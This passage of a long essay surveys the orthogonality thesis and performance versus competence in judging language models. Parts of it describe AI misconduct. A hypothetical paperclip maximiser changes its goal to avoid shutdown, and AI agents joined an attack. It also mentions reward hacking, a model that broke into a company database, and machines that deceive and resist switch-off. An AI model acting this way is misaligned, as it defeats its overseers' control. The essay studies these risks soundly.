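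They also consider whether one could defend the orthogonality thesis by appealing to relativism. They argue that if no goal is better than any other, reflecting on goals is pointless. But then anyone who warns of "risk" is only reporting their own ethics, and people with other ethics may welcome the outcome. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical of moral realism, yet says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. The thesis also does not depend on relativism, because someone who believes in moral truths can consistently think that a machine might be indifferent to them.

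Even the full Tall Order might not protect people. Bostrom discusses the possibility that hedonistic utilitarianism, on which pleasure is the only good and suffering the only evil, is the true morality. If it is, a superintelligence that knew this and acted on it would turn as much matter as it could into *hedonium*, whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. The superintelligence would recycle human brains because they produce pleasure inefficiently. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe becomes hedonium.

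This plan is a more extreme version of the dopamine drip, and the machine would have reached it by judging its goals correctly. Most people would see the plan as a reason to reject the moral theory. But anyone who concludes from the plan's absurdity that the machine failed to judge its goals is assuming that the true morality contains nothing people would find absurd.

### When an agent would rewrite its final goal

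A machine that judges its options by its current goal will normally keep that goal, but the same standard can sometimes lead it to change the goal. Häggström imagines a stronger machine, devoted to ecosystems, that captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts conservation as its goal. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

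Häggström had already explored such cases with two colleagues in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020), which gives three conditions that account for most of them. The artificial general intelligence (AGI) must expect that changing its goal will serve the old one. It must care how other agents will treat it. Those agents must be able to observe its goal at least partly, since otherwise they would have no reason to treat it differently after the change.

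Their opening story is about a young paperclip maximiser whose programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 10% chance of surviving as it is and would then make a million paperclips, for an expected total of 100,000. If it visibly changes its goal to give half the weight to the programmers' wishes, it is sure to survive and will make 500,000. It makes the change because its original goal favours the higher expected total. Years later, when it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to because its goal now includes the programmers' wishes.

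Miller and colleagues describe many other reasons for a change:

- *Bargaining.* Two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. One that would truly hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, unless it meets another like itself.
- *Blackmail.* A machine that has made itself averse to giving in, and can prove it, is a poor target.
- *Enemies.* A paperclip maximiser expects to meet hostile agents, so it gives itself a strong dislike of green paperclips. The enemies make green paperclips to hurt it, which is what its original goal required.

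A series of such changes can end up working against the original goal. In one example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser join forces, and both adopt the goal of making both objects. Then a powerful third machine, whose goal is to make thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips, threatens them with war. They calculate that adopting its goal would produce enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips, so they adopt it. The former paperclip maximiser now works to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change was reasonable by the goal it had at the time. It could have prevented this by making the first change only on condition that later ones also served its original goal.

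A final goal can also stop making sense when the machine learns more. A machine built to maximise the number of souls that reach heaven may conclude that there is no heaven. Theorists call this an *ontological crisis*. Miller and colleagues distinguish it from *wireheading*, in which a machine tampers with the internal counter that records its success. They argue that such a machine has not changed its goal, because its goal must always have been the number on the counter.

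These cases are a problem for the strong orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in any given environment. An intelligent machine among other powerful agents will see the advantages of changing its goal, while a less intelligent one may not, so intelligence affects which goals machines keep. Where many equally matched machines struggle to survive, they might all end up with nearly the same goal, one suited to winning allies and deterring enemies. These cases don't affect the weak thesis, which requires only that each combination of goal and intelligence be possible in some environment.

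This gives only limited support to critics who expect intelligence to improve a machine's goals. The machine moves towards whatever goal other agents will reward, which is good for people only while people have something it needs. Miller and colleagues say the orthogonality thesis applies in full to a machine far more powerful than any other agent, which is the situation Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

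### The claim that intelligence comes with values

Bostrom's thesis treats having goals as separable from knowing how to reach them. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the two are inseparable in real minds. Animals' senses and values evolved together because both helped them survive. Pain and bitter tastes are evaluations that also predict harm. Vision picks out food and danger and mostly ignores everything else. He concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", and that values are filters a mind uses to pick out what is relevant.

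Without such filters, he argues, a mind would face the frame problem. A chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns would have to consider 30^60 sequences, or roughly 4 × 10^88, and the real world is much less orderly than chess. If a machine judged every possible step only by how many paperclips it eventually led to, it could never finish calculating. It could not even list all the obstacles to its plan, such as termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds. He concludes that a single-minded maximiser would not be intelligent enough to threaten anyone.

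In his view, language models avoid the problem because they learned what is relevant from human writing, and learned human values along with it. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose a word such as "wrong", because that is how people write. If asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it will suggest machinery and materials but never feeding people into the factory, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

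This describes well how a chatbot usually answers such a request, and it helps explain why language models follow intended meanings more often than the old stories predicted. But it doesn't establish that an intelligent system must have acceptable goals. A mind needs some way to decide what is relevant, but its criteria need not be moral. A pickpocket is very good at noticing unbuttoned pockets. AlphaZero selects promising moves in Go, which has far more possible sequences than chess, and evaluates them only by their chance of winning. Heylighen himself describes the values that evolution produces as basically selfish.

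Heylighen's account of language models also relies heavily on their learning to predict text, which is only the first stage of training. Any human judgement the agents at Hugging Face had absorbed from text rarely kept them from joining the attack. Heylighen accepts that reward hacking is a problem and that users can get round a model's safeguards. He also says that a language model has no goals of its own and takes them from its users. If so, the same intelligence can serve a doctor or a blackmailer, which is close to what Bostrom claimed.

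His argument is more persuasive as a claim about which systems people are likely to build. Training shapes abilities and values together, so developers do not pick a level of intelligence and then add any goal they like. But this connection can also make a model's values worse, as it did when MacDiarmid and colleagues' models learned to reward hack.

### Without the word "intelligent"

Much of this dispute disappears if each side describes what it expects a machine to do without using the word "intelligent". On Legg and Hutter's measure, a machine that knows what its makers meant and pursues something else can score as high as any other. The same machine is not intelligent in the sense that the account of the Munk debate attributes to Mitchell, but its abilities are the same under either definition. If it can acquire resources, deceive people and resist being switched off, those who fear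 it can make their argument without calling it intelligent.

The remaining disagreement is about how machines will behave. Müller and Cannon expect that a machine able to plan across the whole world could also question its final goal, and they see no good reason why it would not revise that goal. Häggström agrees that it could question the goal but expects it to judge the goal by the standard it already has. His argument is strongest for a machine with a single precise goal. A person who reconsiders their life usually has several concerns, none of them fully worked out, and can use some to criticise the others. A machine with similarly mixed goals could do the same, and its conclusions would depend on what those goals were and how strong each was.

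Today's language models are more like that second machine, as the occasional scruples of the agents at Hugging Face suggest. Training a model to reflect can also change what it does, as Gurnee and colleagues found in their experiment with ethical principles. But the researchers chose those principles, and the model did not discover them through its own intelligence.

Häggström adds a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that allows for positions between the two extremes. Armstrong pictures a machine's final goal moving through the space of possible goals as the machine reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goal could come to rest almost anywhere. Under the Moral Realism Tall Order, it always ends at the one true morality. It might also never settle, or there might be a limited number of resting places, some good for people and some terrible. In that last case, designers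 could not choose just any lasting goal for a machine, but they could try to start it close enough to a good resting place that its own reflection would take it there.

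## What a failure shows about understanding and intelligence

A critic who uses the argument from bizarre conclusions against an existing system infers from its mistake that it lacks an ability. Teachers make the same inference, and they are often right. A child who gets every long division problem wrong probably can't do long division. But the child may instead have misread the instructions, run out of time or been unable to see the board, and a teacher who hasn't ruled these out doesn't yet know whether the child can do long division.

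### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky gave the standard account of this problem in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). A speaker's *competence* is her knowledge of her language, and her *performance* is how she uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. She may say "I swimmed yesterday" even though she knows the past tense is "swam". She will probably also fail to follow "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", which is grammatical. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. She knows the grammar, but she can't hold three unfinished clauses in memory at once.

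Psychologists who study infants and animals rely on the distinction between performance and competence, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that AI researchers should too. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when they watch puppet shows, they stare longer at objects that float in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall, and may drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

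Researchers can also use the distinction to confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that live with people do not learn to speak, but this might be because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. His failure is much better evidence of a missing ability than other chimpanzees' failure to speak, because the shape of his vocal tract cannot explain it.

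Firestone describes similar checks on programs that recognise images. Tiny changes to a picture, some invisible to people, can make a program completely misidentify what the picture shows. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool programs after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. The changes that made these programs label a cat as a dog also made the picture look doglike to people. Programs also label some meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, the people tended to choose the same labels as the programs.

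One failure remained after such checks. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge simple relations between shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes were touching, but they did little better than chance at judging whether they were the same. Limited visual acuity could not explain this, and neither could a restricted list of answers, since people could also answer only "same" or "different". Firestone concludes that these networks really lacked something that people have.

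### Word fragments and letters

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They use *anthropocentric bias* to mean judging models by human standards without a good reason. Examples include assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability, and assuming that a method no human would use cannot be real competence. Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, which is not the method schools teach, but on their view it would still be competence if it worked for numbers in general.

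The best-known example of a misleading failure is counting the letter r in "strawberry". Chatbots often answered two instead of three, and many people took this as proof that chatbots could not think. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model does not receive letters. Software first cuts the text into tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and replaces each with a number. The model can answer correctly only if it has learned which letters each number stands for. The paper compares this with a limit on perception. A person who had only ever heard the word might make the same mistake without being any worse at counting.

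Spelling the word out first largely removes this obstacle, because the letters then appear separately in the text. Models that reason before answering often do this without a reminder, and usually answer correctly.

A dispute about analogies is harder to settle. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 solved problems such as "If *abc* becomes *abd*, what should *ijk* become?" at least as well as the average person. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tested models on similar problems using a scrambled alphabet, and the models did much worse while people did not. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the scrambled version also requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which models did badly, and that a model able to write and run code solved the problems.

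Counting is a different ability from seeing an analogy, so trouble with counting could hide a model's skill at analogies. But Lewis and Mitchell had also checked whether the models could name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet, and they mostly could. Webb's group therefore has to argue that the models could take one step through the alphabet but lost track when they had to combine several.

Millière and Rathkopf describe two other possible obstacles. The first is insufficient computation. They ask an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before answering to complete a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars but had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favours "jars", and after more it favours the correct answer, "glow sticks". The second obstacle is interference. Neel Nanda and colleagues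 studied a small network that had learned a general method for a kind of addition but kept giving wrong answers to new problems, because answers it had memorised earlier in training interfered with the method.

### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a failure should count. Suppose that a critic thinks it equally likely that a system has an ability and that it lacks it. With the ability, the system would fail a certain test with a probability of 0.1, and without it, 0.9. The system fails. The probability that it has the ability is now

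(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10

The critic can be fairly confident that the ability is missing. Now suppose that the test also contains an unrelated obstacle, such as having to count letters, so that even a system with the ability fails with a probability of 0.6. The same failure then leaves

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40

The failure still counts against the system, but not by much. A second test without the obstacle would tell the critic far more.

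| Result | Probability that the system has the ability |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 50% |
| Fails a test with no obstacle | 10% |
| Fails a test with the obstacle | 40% |
| Fails with the obstacle, then fails without it | about 7% |
| Fails with the obstacle, then succeeds without it | about 86% |

Repeating the original test is much less useful. If fifty questions about letters produce fifty wrong answers with the same cause, those answers provide little more evidence than one would.

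The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. If the system's earlier successes had made the critic 90% sure that it had the ability, a failure with no obstacle would lower this only to 50%. A critic who wants a stronger conclusion must find another explanation for the successes, for instance by showing that the system had memorised the answers.

The same calculation applies to the Maverick Nanny. If its measure of happiness rates the dopamine drip highest, it will choose the drip whether or not it understands what its makers meant. The choice is then equally likely in both cases, so it does not change the odds that the machine understands. Premise 2 of the argument from bizarre conclusions is true only if a machine with understanding would be much less likely to choose the drip, which depends on the machine's goal.

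### Obstacles as excuses

A sceptic can object that appeals to competence could excuse any failure. Someone could claim that a coin is competent at forecasting the weather but that conditions have always been against it. In the numerical example, a defender could cite so many obstacles that even a system with the ability would be expected to fail 90% of the time. A failure would then not lower the probability that the system has the ability below 50%, so the test would provide no evidence about it.

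The defender therefore needs evidence of the obstacle other than the failure it is supposed to explain. The strongest evidence comes from removing the obstacle and seeing whether performance recovers, as it does when a model spells out "strawberry". But the help must not supply the missing ability. A child who gets the right answer with a calculator has not shown that they could already multiply. The defender's case is also stronger if the same obstacle causes failures on tasks unrelated to the disputed ability, and if the defender predicts which questions the system will get wrong.

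Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to find out whether an obstacle caused a failure is to look inside the model. If researchers could see the model compute a correct intermediate answer that another process then overrode, as in Nanda's network, they would have real evidence that an obstacle was to blame. Millière and Rathkopf also warn that researchers can find a pattern that looks like the ability in question but contributes little to what the model does.

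*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses systems that rely on external support, such as a memory. A model that fails after researchers remove its memory may have lost something it needs to use its ability. Researchers can't tell from the drop in score alone whether the model or the memory had the ability.

Some linguists doubt that the distinction applies to language models. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* that people find sentences like the one about the mouse harder as the number of clauses grows, and that limited memory explains this well. They see no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences.

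Other results suggest that a model's failure can depend on how it is tested. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, whereas the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. The models could therefore do something they had seemed unable to do in the first test. This does not show that memory limits the models in the way it limits people, which is the comparison that matters most to Ziv and colleagues.

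### The Tower of Hanoi

Apple researchers started the best-known dispute of this kind in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues. They tested models that reason before answering on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The minimum number of moves for *n* discs is 2^*n* − 1, which is 7 for 3 discs and 1,023 for 10.

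Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy versions of the puzzles. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and beyond a certain point both kinds failed completely. As the reasoning models approached that point, they began to write less reasoning, although they were well under their output limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in that puzzle, but it went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning does not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

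Alex Lawsen answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He wrote it with Claude's help, and later called it a joke that had got out of hand and admitted that it contained mistakes. Two of its points still deserve an answer. The models had lost marks for not solving some of the larger river-crossing puzzles, which are impossible because six or more pairs of travellers cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. And when Lawsen asked models to write a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, rather than list the moves themselves, they generally wrote one that worked.

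He also argued that the models ran out of space, which is true only of the largest puzzles. If each move takes ten tokens, the solution for 15 discs takes about 330,000 tokens, far more than the models' limit of 64,000. The solution for 10 discs takes about 10,000, so lack of space does not explain why models had already failed at that size.

An accumulation of small mistakes may explain the failure better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes each move in the Tower of Hanoi correctly 99% of the time. It will complete 5 discs (31 moves) in about 73% of attempts, 7 discs (127 moves) in about 28%, and 10 discs almost never. This looks like a sudden collapse at a certain level of complexity, but the model is no worse at any single move. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this idea by giving models both the plan and the facts for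 a long but simple task. The models still made errors, and they made more once earlier errors had appeared in their context. Reasoning before each answer reduced this effect.

Long solutions and impossible puzzles do not explain every failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, and models still had trouble at around 8 discs. When the same researchers used only solvable versions of the river crossing, models solved it with more than 100 pairs, though with a large enough boat this needs only a simple repeated pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes early in a short, solvable river crossing, perhaps because it had seen fewer examples of that puzzle.

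Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. In each call, they gave a small language model the current position and the strategy and asked for one move, then chose each move by a vote among several answers. The model could clearly follow the rules. But people had supplied the strategy and divided up the work, so the result is little evidence of whether the model could have organised such a long task on its own. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that newer models do organise long tasks, even when every attempt at cheating counts as a failure.

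### Correct definitions and wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan start from a model's success rather than its failure. When a student explains a concept correctly, a teacher normally assumes that she understands it. Mancoridis and her colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, and a good exam question catches most of them. A model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, so a correct answer to the same question doesn't show that it understands the concept. They call a correct answer without understanding a *potemkin*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

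"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. They then had to use the concepts by classifying examples, producing new ones and editing existing ones. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that did not rhyme, and it said so when asked whether the word rhymed.

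The models failed to produce or edit examples correctly about 40% of the time, even for concepts they had already defined correctly. They classified about 72% of examples of these concepts correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers reported this classification result as 0.55, which is the error rate doubled so that guessing would score 1.

One reply is that using a concept often takes other skills. Rhyme depends on sound, and a language model learns about sound only indirectly, from spelling and from what people write about it. This could explain the poem but not the mistakes about game theory. A second reply is that people can also define concepts they cannot use. Many students can state the rules for the subjunctive but get it wrong in conversation. The argument depends on such gaps being smaller in people, which Mancoridis and colleagues mostly assume rather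 than measure on the same questions.

The exchange about the poem is more damaging than a simple mistake because the model rejected its own answer. The researchers tested separately for this kind of inconsistency by asking models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking them which it was. GPT-4o was often inconsistent, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is random and lower scores are more consistent. Models trained to reason first, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, scored close to zero. Many of GPT-4o's failures therefore seem to come from answering too quickly rather than from a fixed inability, though a model can be consistent and still be wrong.

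Despite its limits, the study is a good reason to treat a model's correct definition of a concept as weaker evidence that it understands the concept. Suppose only 5% of people who misunderstand a concept could define it correctly, but 90% of models that misunderstand it could, because they were trained on hundreds of textbook definitions. A correct definition would then be strong evidence that a person understands the concept, but almost no evidence that a model does.

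### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

In an old riddle, a father and son are in a car crash. The father dies, and when the boy reaches the operating theatre, the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother, and language models reliably give it. But Grzankowski and colleagues describe how models kept giving this answer even in versions where the *mother* had died in the crash or the surgeon was explicitly a man. One user took this as proof that AI was still at the stage of "pure regurgitation".

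People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Psychologists conclude that a familiar question calls up a familiar answer before people have checked the details, not that these people can't read or have never understood the story.

Human reasoning also varies with small changes in wording. In an experiment by Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982), people had to decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Hardly anyone chose correctly when the rule was about letters and numbers, but about three quarters did when it was about the drinking age, even though the two problems have the same logical form. Machines should therefore be compared with how people actually reason, which critics often forget. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term *anthropofabulation*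 for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

We can still learn a good deal from altered puzzles. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a test by Tomer Ullman based on a classic problem about beliefs. Someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly said that she would think it contained chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still said that she believed it was chocolate. He concluded that the model probably did not understand other minds.

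Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors arose instead because the models failed to infer that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers stated this explicitly. The models could represent what the person believed once they were told what she could see.

This doesn't fully vindicate the models, because people normally work out for themselves what someone can see, and a system that needed such reminders would judge everyday situations poorly. But it identifies the fault more precisely. A developer who accepted Pi's diagnosis over Ullman's would try to teach the model about transparent bags rather than about beliefs.

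### Whether abilities come together

Critics often infer a general lack of intelligence from one missing ability. Loosemore needs this inference to show that the Maverick Nanny would be harmless. He thinks a machine so confused about pleasure would probably destroy its own circuits before it could put anyone on a dopamine drip. He objects to the *Golem Genie* of Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm (2012), which combines an unprecedented power to reshape the world with a literal-minded insistence on precise rules. He thinks no real mind could have both.

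Good statistical evidence shows that abilities tend to go together. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject usually did well in others, and later researchers have found the same pattern in almost every set of mental tests. The pattern is even stronger in language models. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) compared the scores of dozens of models on standard tests and found that a single underlying dimension accounted for about 80% of the differences between them. A model that is better at mathematics is usually also better at law and programming.

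How much this supports Loosemore depends on how strong the correlation is. Suppose that scores on two abilities follow bell curves and that a system is two standard deviations above average on the first, which puts it in roughly the top 2%. If the correlation between the abilities is 0.9, the chance that it is below average on the second is less than 1 in 10,000. If the correlation is 0.5, the chance is about 12%.

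The high correlations between models also come partly from how developers make them. Larger models trained on more text improve at almost everything that text covers, and the standard tests mostly measure those things. The correlation is therefore little evidence about abilities that training leaves out. Firestone lists machines that could do university mathematics but failed to add up seven ones, and a program that beat champion quiz players but placed Toronto in the United States. Recent models rarely make those mistakes, but their abilities are still uneven. Claude Mythos 5 was skilled enough to break into a security company's database, yet it persuaded itself that the company was not real.

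People can be just as uneven, especially after brain injuries. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, an accountant who had lost part of his frontal lobes in an operation to remove a tumour. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests and could reason sensibly about social and moral problems described to him. But he lost his savings in a business venture his family had warned him against, divorced twice, and could spend hours deciding where to eat. Anyone judging his intelligence by these decisions would have predicted much lower test scores.

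EVR's case is also a reason not to make too much of uneven profiles. He became no more dangerous or effective, and his poor judgement ruined most of what he tried to do. Loosemore would expect the same of a machine whose fault affects all its practical decisions. Defenders of the Nanny scenario have to suppose a fault that affects only the machine's goals. Neither the correlations between tests nor cases like EVR's show how likely such a fault is, because none of them measures goals.

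### Block's machine

If a failure does not rule out understanding, a success may not prove it. The philosopher Ned Block made this point about success in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), responding to Alan Turing's suggestion that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it can't reliably tell it from a person.

Block imagines that programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and store them all in a machine. When a judge types a message, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with that message and types the next line. When the judge replies, it searches for one that begins with all three messages, and so on. Its replies would be as sensible as the programmers' own. Yet Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because it only looks things up, and all the intelligence on display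 belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 30 turns, the machine would have to store 10^90 conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block replies that his point is about what intelligence is, and that even an impossible machine can show that good conversation and intelligence are different.

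The size of the machine matters when assessing a real system, though. Stuart Shieber argued in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that if a machine of realistic size can hold a sensible conversation about whatever the judge chooses, it cannot have stored all its answers in advance and must have a more compact way of producing them. The largest language models have trillions of adjustable numbers, far too few to store Block's table.

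This rules out a complete table but not a mixture of memorised pieces and simple rules for combining them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) stresses that very different systems can produce the same output, and proposes building deliberately unintelligent programs to try to match a model's test score. If such a program succeeds, the score is not good evidence of understanding. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA persuaded some users that it understood them, mostly by turning their own statements into questions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that better conversation could make this illusion stronger.

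Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes a way to tell the difference by examining a system's internal states. A system *represents* a feature of the world if one of these states meets four conditions: it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it makes the system's behaviour robust against small changes in the situation, and the state helps to cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when somebody uses it to find their way, but not when they use it to mop up milk. Yetman argues that language models meet them in at least some cases. He has in mind evidence like the experiment in which researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and the model's answer changed to match. Block's machine would fail the test because it has no state that stands for spiders, only stored conversations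 that mention them.

### Degrees of understanding and telling errors

People who argue about whether AI systems understand often assume that a system either does or doesn't. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) considers this a mistake on both sides and recommends asking which tasks a system performs reliably and under what conditions. We already talk about people's understanding this way. A patient with diabetes may understand which foods raise her blood sugar, her nurse may also understand how insulin lowers it, and a specialist may understand why the treatment fails in some patients. None of them understands everything about diabetes, and it would be odd to say that only the specialist understands it at all.

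On this view, the models in the study by Mancoridis and colleagues partly understood the concepts they could define. An absurd answer shows one limit of a system's understanding, and anyone deciding how far to trust the system needs to find many such limits.

The opposing view is that some errors show that a system never understood. In an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a pupil learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and does it correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When his teacher protests, he says that he is going on in the same way. It is more likely that he had been following a different rule all along, one that gives the right answers up to 1,000, than that he understood "add two" 500 times and then stopped. Yudkowsky had the same worry about a machine that learns to recognise smiles from examples, and Mancoridis and colleagues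 have it about models that can recite definitions.

Grzankowski and colleagues set out this reasoning as an argument. If a model has an ability, it should succeed reliably at any task for which that ability is enough. When it fails at such a task, we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes. They accept that such arguments can work, but say it is hard to tell where one ability ends and another begins. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when they learn that one of their beliefs is false. A machine without this discomfort has no beliefs if the discomfort is part of what a belief is, but if it only happens to accompany beliefs in people, its absence doesn't show that the machine lacks beliefs. Anyone who says that an error reveals a lack of understanding therefore has to decide, on grounds other than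 the error itself, which parts of human understanding are essential.

The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem because they fit different patterns of error. If a system makes an error only under some wordings and corrects it when asked to check, this suggests that it has the ability but does not always use it. An error that persists through every rewording, when no one can find anything blocking the ability, suggests that the system is following a different rule, as Wittgenstein's pupil does.

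Even a perfectly consistent error can have a cause other than misunderstanding. Yetman points out that somebody who always holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will get lost as reliably as other people find their way. A better map would not help them. We could distinguish this person from somebody with a bad map by asking them to point out a street on their map. Similarly, we could ask the Maverick Nanny to predict what its makers would say about the drip. If it expected them to be delighted, it would have misunderstood them. If it correctly expected horror and had ordered the pumps anyway, it would have understood them, and the fault would be in its goal.
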